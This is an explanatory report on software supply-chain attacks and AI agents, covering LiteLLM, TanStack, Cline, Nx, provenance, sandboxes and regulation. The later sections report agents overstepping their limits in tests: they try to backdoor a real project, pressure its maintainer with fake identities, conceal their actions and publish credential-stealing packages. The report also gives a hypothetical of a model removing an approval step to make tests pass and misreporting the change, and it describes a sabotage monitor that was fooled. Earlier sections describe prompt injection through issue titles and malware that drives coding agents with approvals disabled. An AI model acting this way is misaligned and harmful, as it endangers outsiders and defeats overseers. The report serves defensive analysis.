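AI may be making it more dangerous to delay installing security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) warns that agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The company now releases fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first, so that organisations with access can upgrade before the details become public. Everyone else stays vulnerable for longer, but outsiders also have less information to help them find the flaw.

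### Who runs the new code first?

Waiting before installing a new release protects users only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that this turns people without a cooldown into unpaid testers, who get hacked so that others can be warned. Woodruff replies that users who wait rely mostly on security companies, which scan new packages because they earn money from finding malware first.

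The evidence partly supports both. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed a user's computer, and PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If every user had been waiting, that crash would not have happened that day. But three days later, reports from researchers whom PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. Several security companies also reported the malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework. Scanners can therefore catch some malware without relying on early victims, at least when it acts soon after installation. The reply is weaker for carefully disguised code, which scanners often miss, and nobody has measured how detection times would change if most people waited.

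Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release for a few days before anyone can install it normally. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would learn of any release they hadn't made. The LiteLLM team took nearly 80 minutes to notice the October release. With a queue, they would have noticed it before anyone could install it normally.

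A queue would also protect people who never configure anything. Paterson notes that a developer may set a wait for a project, but a single install command run outside that project ignores the wait. For this reason, PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine.

The queue would shift the burden to registries and to developers who publish often. A developer with a chain of four packages, each needing the new version of the one before, could wait twelve days under a three-day queue. Paterson points to Debian, which has long held packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version, and suggests charging companies for faster review. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but thinks instant publication is hard to take away now that developers expect it. As of April 2026, PyPI and similar registries had announced no plans for a queue.

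Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* raises a different objection, that a release's age does not indicate whether it is safe. Sonatype has an interest in this argument because it sells a product for judging releases by other signals, but it accepts a short wait as a safety net. It also welcomes npm's move to run installation scripts only with the user's permission, though that change would not have stopped the startup files in either LiteLLM attack.

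### Trusted publishing and provenance records

Waiting to install a release relies on other people to discover whether it is bad. Publishing controls are meant to ensure that only the project can publish its releases.

Trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after the March attack, replaces a project's stored password with short-lived upload tokens. Each time the authorised pipeline runs, the build service confirms its identity and the registry issues a new token. If LiteLLM had used this in March, the malicious scanner would have found no permanent PyPI token to steal. PyPI can also attach a record showing which pipeline made a release. *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next* (Hopper, 2026) reports that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. A missing PyPI record would have been a similar warning sign, and installers could have checked for it automatically.

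Such a record is a form of provenance. It typically names the source repository, the build instructions and the service that ran them, and it is signed. It works well against impostors. The publisher of postmark-mcp, for example, could have produced a valid record for a copy of the code, but not one naming Postmark's own repository. To notice the difference, a user would still have had to know which repository to expect.

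#### A true record of a malicious release

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. The attack was part of the same campaign that poisoned Mistral's Python library. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains how the packages came to carry valid provenance:

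1. TanStack had an automated check that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. The attackers submitted a change and so got their code to run.
2. That code altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that several of the project's pipelines shared to save time.
3. The real release pipeline later loaded the altered cache. The attackers' code was now running inside it, took its temporary identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages.

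The records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release instructions and GitHub's build service, because the attackers had used the real pipeline. A user who checked each field against the expected values would have accepted the malware. According to TanStack's own review, quoted in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), trusted publishing "has no per-publish review". Once a project has authorised a pipeline, any code that runs inside it with the right permission can publish.

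LiteLLM's October release fits the same pattern, since the company's own pipeline built and signed it. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key and began using temporary keys tied to the pipeline's identity. Thieves no longer have a stored key to steal, but the change would not have stopped an intruder who could operate the pipeline.

#### What stronger records would add

SLSA's second build level requires a hosted build service and a signed record, which npm's provenance provides. The third level also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build cannot alter another's cache and no build can reach the signing key. SLSA argues that such a service would have stopped the TanStack attack, and that reports of "Level 3" packages were wrong because the service that built them lacked this isolation.

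Isolation would have done less against the October intruder, who changed the release instructions. A record of how the source code changed might have helped. SLSA's newer rules for source code cover whether a repository's protections were active and who reviewed a change. The intruder had to switch those protections off, so an installer that required such records could have rejected the release, provided that LiteLLM published them.

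Simple monitoring can catch attacks that the records miss. Both TanStack pipeline runs that released malware failed because a test detected a problem after the packages were published. SLSA estimates that an alert for any publication from a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes.

Maintainers and build services do most of the work these measures require. On GitHub, reaching the third level currently means handing the build over to a shared set of instructions, which makes the project depend on whoever controls them. Users also have work to do, because the records only help if someone checks them. SLSA suggests that a trusted party check the records once and publish a signed summary.

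### Component inventories

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, usually with their versions and suppliers and sometimes their hashes. It mainly helps after a warning, when a company needs to find every machine that has a certain release, but it doesn't block anything.

Complete software inventories would have helped with the LiteLLM compromise, because about 1,700 other packages could have installed the malicious version without the user choosing it. A company could have searched its inventories and found "litellm 1.82.8" in minutes, provided they listed what was actually installed that morning. If a build server fetches the newest version on every run, an inventory from the previous week may be out of date.

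AI versions of these lists add models and their training data, and the two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for both. A useful inventory for an agent would also include its skills, MCP servers, hooks, chat templates and instruction files, each with a hash. Much of that is hard to collect automatically, because few public skills declare their dependencies and an agent can install a new package mid-session. A model's entry may also omit training data that the developer never disclosed, and a list can't show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

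### Sandboxes and network limits

All of the defences so far can fail, and then the damage depends on what the malicious code can reach. A sandbox limits which files the code can open and which network addresses it can contact. Because the operating system or a separate machine enforces those limits, they hold even if the model has been manipulated or the code runs without the model's involvement.

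Matsuoka describes a test that compared such limits with written warnings. Researchers sent OpenClaw agents messages designed to copy themselves into the agent's startup file, run after a restart and spread to other agents. Across all conditions, 63 percent of attempts succeeded. When the agent ran in a temporary sandbox that couldn't write to the real startup file, no attempt completed the whole sequence. The most specific warning added to the agent's instructions reduced the success rate only from 65 to 37 percent.

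A filter that blocked dangerous commands could stop the immediate harm without removing the planted text or stopping its spread. That text could still cause harm if the agent later gained more permissions.

The sandbox can be inconvenient because its temporary environment also discards changes that the user wanted to keep, which may help explain why people leave it off. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox enabled. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, but many users will evidently go without a protection that they have to find and switch on themselves.

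Limits on network access work best when the list of permitted destinations is short and specific. Such a list would have stopped the LiteLLM malware in March from sending stolen data to its server. But malware can also send data through a service that the list has to allow. Many developers' machines need to reach GitHub, for example, so malware that finds a suitable GitHub token could upload the data to a public repository. Preventing this requires restricting what the program may do on GitHub, or keeping tokens that can create repositories off the machine. Even a very strict list would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it sent the stolen emails through Postmark, the service it was meant to use.

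A sandbox also has to cover every part of the agent, including the MCP servers that Codex's sandbox leaves out. The software that handles each permitted route out of the sandbox can have flaws too. In July 2026, according to Matsuoka, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a restricted network through a previously unknown vulnerability in the server that supplied them with packages.

Strict allowlists also create extra work. The one that Fu and colleagues tested against altered router replies blocked many harmless calls. Each block would have interrupted a developer, who might then loosen the rules.

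### Credentials the agent never holds

Most of the malware in these incidents looked for passwords and keys, so one remedy is to keep them out of its reach. The agent sends its request to a separate program, often called a broker, which adds the key and forwards the request. Malware that searches the agent's files and environment variables then finds nothing that works elsewhere. It can still misuse the service through the broker while it is running, but the attacker can't sell the key or use it later. The broker can also set limits, such as on spending or on which models the agent may use.

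Brokers such as LiteLLM's gateway concentrate risk. PyTorchKR notes that the gateway keeps the keys for all of an organisation's model providers in one database, so a compromise can expose every one of those accounts. A broker therefore needs more protection than any single agent.

Credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do with a copy. After the October release, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, so a one-hour token might have expired by then, but a one-day token would not have. Short lifetimes help less while the malware is still running, because it can request new tokens, as the malicious agent-framework versions did from Azure.

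A credential's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. LiteLLM's Agent Platform only needed to propose code changes, but Jensen and Wang explain that its GitHub token carried all of the owner's rights. If the token had only allowed proposing changes to one repository, the intruder who took it could not have disabled the release protections or extracted other engineers' tokens so easily. Setting up such a limited token takes a few minutes for each agent, and somebody has to adjust it whenever the agent's job changes.

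### Permissions for each tool, and new consent for updates

Giving each tool separate permissions applies the same idea. A skill that formats documents could have access to one folder and no network, while an email server could contact its provider but read no local files. A password stealer in either one would find little to steal and might be unable to send it anywhere.

SIGIL, the system by Shen and colleagues described earlier, enforces such permissions whenever an agent loads a skill. This matters partly because skills that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as when one reads private notes and another posts text online. SIGIL mitigated 90.2 percent of such combinations in the researchers' tests. Auditing used less than 3 percent of the usage included in a typical $20 monthly AI subscription. Writing accurate permission lists takes more work, which falls to skill authors,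 who gain little from it.

An update that requests more access should require new consent. This would have exposed the plugin attacks by Li and colleagues, which added hooks through an update. It would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the tool already had the permission to send email that it needed to add the secret recipient. Catching that update would require consent for every code change or a rule about who may receive email. Since users may get used to accepting frequent requests, a registry or an employer is probably better placed to review routine updates, leaving the user to decide about requests for more access.

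### Cleaning up

Deleting the malicious package is only the first part of recovery. PyTorchKR's summary tells people affected by the October release to delete the malicious files before they reinstall LiteLLM, because starting the installer can otherwise run the startup file that the malware left behind.

The next step is to replace every secret that the machine could reach, including those the malware isn't known to have taken. Old credentials have to stop working before anyone issues new ones, and the new ones have to come from a clean machine, or the intruder may collect them too. Aqua Security's attackers may have obtained new tokens this way after the first theft from Trivy. LiteLLM took more drastic action in October. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was sure of, assumed that the attacker had every token, and began revoking them all. This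 stopped normal work on the project, which a company with fewer tokens and narrower permissions could have avoided.

Agents add more places to clean after a compromise, because memory, skills, plugins, hooks, instruction files and settings can each hold a planted instruction. In the OpenClaw test, planted text survived five restarts in all 90 trials, so restarting an agent does not show that it is clean. Restoring a backup made after the infection may bring the instruction back. The agent could also have damaged the backup if its credentials allowed it to change backups. A safe recovery therefore needs a copy from before the infection that the agent could not write to, and hashes to show what has changed since.

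### What laws and guidance require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, creates the most specific legal duties for makers of this software. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its secure-design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

EU law requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident affecting it, to send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notice for an incident. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. An incident counts as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or its users' systems, which fits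 a backdoored release. The rules also cover products that were already on sale.

Open-source software is exempt when nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares an MCP server for free has no duty to report, and hosting a package on a registry does not by itself count as putting it on the market. A company that sells a product built on the same code is responsible for that product. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, such as foundations, have lighter duties and face no fines. The rules are meant to place the cost of compliance on companies that earn money from the software, though these companies may still send volunteers more questions.

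From December 2027, manufacturers must also keep an SBOM that covers at least their direct dependencies. An SBOM that listed only those would have missed many copies of LiteLLM, which was often installed as a dependency of a dependency.

The law can speed up warnings, but its 24-hour deadline is long compared with these attacks. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours, so a manufacturer could have met the deadline after all the downloads had taken place.

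Guidance elsewhere is voluntary. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Supply-chain vulnerabilities are fourth, and other entries cover misuse of tools, excessive privileges, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory. The list also recommends giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. It is a useful checklist, but an agent can be documented as compliant even when its sandbox is turned off.

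In the United States, the standards agency NIST published secure development practices for generative AI in 2024 to supplement its general framework. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on securing AI agents, and the following month it began a standards initiative for agents. The cybersecurity agency CISA proposed new minimum contents for SBOMs in August 2025, including a hash for each component. A company could use the hash to tell a genuine file from an altered one with the same version number.

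### Should MCP be safe by default?

MCP's official software kit starts a local server by running a command from the agent's configuration. The security company OX described this as a vulnerability in the kit in an advisory published on 15 April 2026, because an application that lets outsiders influence the command also lets them run programs. According to OX, Anthropic considers the behaviour intended and expects developers who use the kit to check the commands.

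The argument for changing the kit is that thousands of projects build on it, and some of their developers will forget the check. A safer default would protect all of them. If the check is left to adopters, developers have to fix the same flaw in each project separately, as happened with the inference servers that copied one another's unsafe message handling.

Anthropic also has a good argument, because this feature is meant to start programs and the kit can't distinguish the computer owner's commands from a stranger's. A fixed list of permitted programs would also block many legitimate servers and might not stop an attacker who uses a permitted program to fetch a malicious package.

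LiteLLM was one of the adopters that needed a fix. Its gateway let users with a valid key add and test MCP servers, so they could have chosen a command for the gateway to run. Since version 1.83.7, the first stable release with the fix, only administrators can do this. A default in the kit could not have imposed this restriction, because only LiteLLM had a record of which users were administrators.

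The kit could still reduce the harm when an adopter gets this wrong, for example by starting each server in a sandbox unless the developer turns it off. The protocol's security guidance already recommends sandboxing local servers. Sandboxing by default would break some servers that need wide access, and their authors would have to declare what they need. These drawbacks seem reasonable, given how few people enable a sandbox when it is optional.

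## Can AI agents themselves install, plant or spread backdoors?

People planted almost all the backdoors described so far, and the agents were mostly where the code ran. But an agent can install malware by mistake, or carry out an attacker's plan using access the attacker lacks. In tests during 2026, some agents attacked outside software without being asked.

### Invented package names

A language model writes package names by predicting what is likely to come next, so it sometimes produces a plausible name that belongs to no package. If an agent tries to install a package by that name, the registry normally returns an error and the agent looks for something else.

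In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the nonexistent package names in their answers and publishes malware under those names. If an agent then tries to install one of these packages, the command succeeds, so the agent never gets the error that would have exposed its mistake.

Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages each model mentioned didn't exist at the time, and between 2.2 and 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented package name.

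In an earlier study that asked the same questions of models from 2023 and 2024, commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the names on average, and open-weight models 21.7 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's set, has caught up with the commercial models, at 4.8 percent. The lowest rate among commercial models has barely changed, from 3.59 percent then to 3.63 percent now. Newer models have since come out, and their rates may differ.

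All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. But few people seem to be trying. Only about 1 percent of the invented names became real packages within six months. Churilov had accidentally left a list of names public during that time, and people registered the listed names no faster than the unlisted ones. One invented name was used for malware after the tests, and at least 23 had previously hosted malware that the registries had removed.

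If 3 percent of answers contain an invented package name, and somebody registers 1 percent of those names, about 3 answers in 10,000 would point to a package that a stranger has since created. Most of these packages are probably harmless. However, the estimate assumes that every invented name is equally common, and a competent attacker would register the names that models repeat most.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested smaller coding models that people run on their own computers. A classifier flagged 179 of the 823 package names as invented. About half of those didn't exist, while the others were on PyPI but had suspicious descriptions or other details. The paper calls the existing ones squats or low-quality lookalikes, which makes some of them sound more sinister than they are, since one belongs to Mozilla. The most common flagged name, with 36 flags, was "pil", which models write in place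 of "Pillow", the name of an image library. Another was "skimage", the name that Python programs use to load the scikit-image package.

Churilov ran into the same confusion and had to drop 26 names from an earlier list because the models had correctly used them to load a package rather than install one. The mix-up is still dangerous in an install command, which fetches whatever package has that exact name. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A waiting period would help if the package is new, and a list of approved packages would help whether the package is new or old.

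### PromptMink: packages made to attract agents

Attackers can also publish a package that an agent would deliberately choose. ReversingLabs attributes one such campaign, PromptMink, to Famous Chollima, a hacking group that security companies link to North Korea. The group used language models to produce npm packages that looked like useful tools for cryptocurrency software.

The attackers put the malware in dependencies of the visible packages, so an agent that read only the code of the package it was choosing would have found nothing wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that the attackers repeatedly replaced the malicious dependencies while the visible packages kept their good reputation. Researchers counted more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months.

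In one case, a developer using an AI model made a change that added a malicious dependency to a project, exposing the credentials for users' cryptocurrency wallets. ReversingLabs says the group's packages have been more successful at fooling coding agents than at fooling people. This is plausible because an agent may choose a package largely from its name and documentation, and a model can write convincing documentation in minutes. But one AI-assisted change shows only that the method can work, not that agents fall for it more often than hurried developers do.

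### Attackers who use someone else's agent

An agent that handles messages from strangers can give those strangers some of its own access. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, had set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports people filed on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and its title became part of the model's input. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an outsider could get from a title to a release:

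1. Instructions in the title get the sorting agent to run the outsider's code.
2. The code alters a cache that the project's release pipeline also uses, as in the TanStack attack.
3. The release pipeline loads the altered cache, and the outsider's code copies the credentials for publishing Cline.

Khan published these findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent and began to replace its credentials, but missed a token that still worked. On 17 February someone used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm, where it stayed for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. The thief probably used the method Khan described, since Khan had already noticed signs of it in Cline's pipeline.

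The unauthorised version of Cline installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that its users hadn't asked for. Installing OpenClaw did little harm by itself, but whoever published the version could just as easily have used it to deliver a password stealer.

In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, the attackers used AI agents after their malware had reached the victim's machine. They published malicious versions of Nx on npm that collected keys and tokens and also searched for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If the malware found one of these tools, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and prompted it in plain English to list files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or other secrets. The malware then uploaded the stolen data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

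The AI tools gave this malware no new access, because it already ran with the user's permissions. But they saved the attackers from having to predict where each developer kept secrets. Some of the tools refused the request, which an ordinary file-search program would not do.

An attacker can also use their own agent. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw proposed changes to several open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and Datadog, to make their build pipelines run its code. It succeeded in several of them. According to SOCRadar, the account also carried out the theft from Trivy that preceded the March attack on LiteLLM.

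The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The account's owner wrote that profile, so it is weak evidence of how much the agent did alone. The attacks used well-known mistakes in how projects set up their pipelines, so a person could also have carried them out, but searching many projects for the same mistakes is tedious work that suits an agent.

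### A backdoor attempt that nobody ordered

In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project during a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI disclosed this in *Incident Report* on 4 August.

The agent's task was to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated company network for security exercises. AISI had given it open internet access so that it could download tools. AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure everything the model could do. The agent's instructions didn't forbid it to act against outsiders or deceive people. AISI explains that the need for such prohibitions hadn't been clear with earlier models.

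The agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent found a repository whose name matched a word from the exercise's theme, which led it to a second developer whose email domain appeared in its network records. Neither developer was connected to AISI, but the agent planned to backdoor one developer's software, wait for a machine in the exercise to install the update, and take control of that machine.

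Over 34 hours, the agent proposed the malicious change on GitHub, used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to hide what it had done when a bystander objected. The maintainer refused the change, which would have infected people working on the project and anyone who later downloaded the installers. Jia Tan's supporters had pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils in a similar way.

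AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were careful. It also found that one agent had left messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts and files that this agent had left behind.

The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The other was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents therefore took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of the Mythos 5 runs, but this is not the rate of attempted backdoors, because most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long campaign and the others included less serious acts.

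In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended limits. This probably encouraged it to look outside those limits, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions did the same.

### The package that 15 systems installed

Mythos 5 had already got malicious code onto other people's machines in a separate Anthropic test. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model registered a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package.

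The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent credentials from that system to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. A scanner that runs suspicious code should therefore have no access to working credentials.

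Here the model had false information about its surroundings, which makes its behaviour somewhat easier to excuse than in AISI's test. Anthropic first said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too strong because it was based on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

### What the model was trying to do

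In its written reasoning, the model often described the people it was attacking as simulated. To find out whether this belief led it to attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious change. In long tasks, the scaffolding periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

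With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three. So the model could recognise the harm when asked, but often attacked anyway during the task.

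The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a CLAUDE.md file in the repository as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use Claude Code have such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model was trying to finish its assigned task. They say their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lacked information about the model's training.

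Anthropic reached a similar view of the PyPI incident and three others in its own tests. It found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no goals beyond the assigned exercise. None of this looks like a backdoor in the model's weights, and there is no sign that the model was trying to gain lasting access for itself. Still, the infected installer would have been just as dangerous to a user who downloaded it, even though the model was only trying to win an exercise.

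#### Other models in the same position

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises in which an agent could attack an unrelated open-source project. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code, and the reason the models gave most often for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
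| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles might continue when there are fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake.

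The low rates for newer Anthropic models may reflect better training, but those models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. In Anthropic's own re-creation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The newer models did better in both sets of tests, but the rates differed so much between the two sets that a company can't rely on either to predict how an agent would behave on its own network.

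### When a model writes its own scaffolding

AI companies use their coding agents to develop those same agents. This gives a flaw in a model a way to outlast the model.

Suppose a company asks its model to make the scaffolding's test suite pass. One test keeps failing because the scaffolding stops to ask for approval before it contacts a new server. The model removes the approval step and describes the change as a fix for an unreliable test, and a busy engineer accepts it. Months later the company trains a more careful model and retires the old one, but the approval step is still missing when the new model runs.

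A model doesn't need a hidden goal to introduce a backdoor. The recklessness that Anthropic describes would be enough. Worse, a model with a backdoor in its weights could write a conventional backdoor into the scaffolding whenever it worked on that code, and the conventional backdoor would remain after the company replaced the weights.

Some links in this chain have happened, while others are inferences from how software works.

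| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries to add malicious code to real software without being asked | Observed during testing | The AISI incident |
| Code that a model published runs on outsiders' machines | Observed during testing | The PyPI package |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights makes a model add unwanted code to a chosen project | Demonstrated in an experiment | Mada's models, which added a harmless line to Linux kernel code |
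| A reviewer approves a flaw that a model hid deliberately | Demonstrated in an experiment | *CyberDual*, with AI reviewers |
| A model puts such a flaw into its own scaffolding | Inferred | No confirmed public case |
| The flaw remains after the company replaces the model | Inferred | Code and weights are stored and updated separately |

The experiments don't give a probability for the whole chain. In *CyberDual*, the researchers had told the models to hide flaws, and Mada had trained the kernel models to add their line. The AISI agent attacked outside software during a security exercise that already called for breaking into systems, whereas a model working on its company's scaffolding would usually have an ordinary programming task. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. I expect models to quietly remove inconvenient checks much more often than they deliberately plant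 backdoors, and removing checks could also do lasting damage.

A company could miss either one even if it reads the model's reasoning. When Anthropic gave the PyPI transcript to a monitor that looked for sabotage and reckless behaviour, the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and would not have flagged it. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. They might be worse at catching a harmful edit to scaffolding, because editing that code is the model's job.

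### Agents that review and repair code

Agents also make this software safer. Claude helped confirm the malicious LiteLLM release in March, and the reviewing models in *CyberDual* stopped most of the deliberate attacks. At one project, hackerbot-claw replaced the instruction file for a Claude agent that reviewed proposed changes. The agent recognised the new text as an attack and refused to follow it. Mythos 5 is available by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

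When a model writes bad code, others can inspect it. An engineer can read a change that removed an approval step and put the step back. Agents make it practical to check every change this way, including the dull ones that people skim.

However, a reviewer built on the same weights as the author may share its blind spots, or even its backdoor. It therefore makes sense, as the *CyberDual* results also suggest, for a company whose model maintains its own scaffolding to use another company's model as a second reviewer and to require a person's approval for any change to permissions, logging or the review process. That approval should come from an account the agent can't use. Otherwise, the agent could approve its own work, as the intruder did with LiteLLM's October release.
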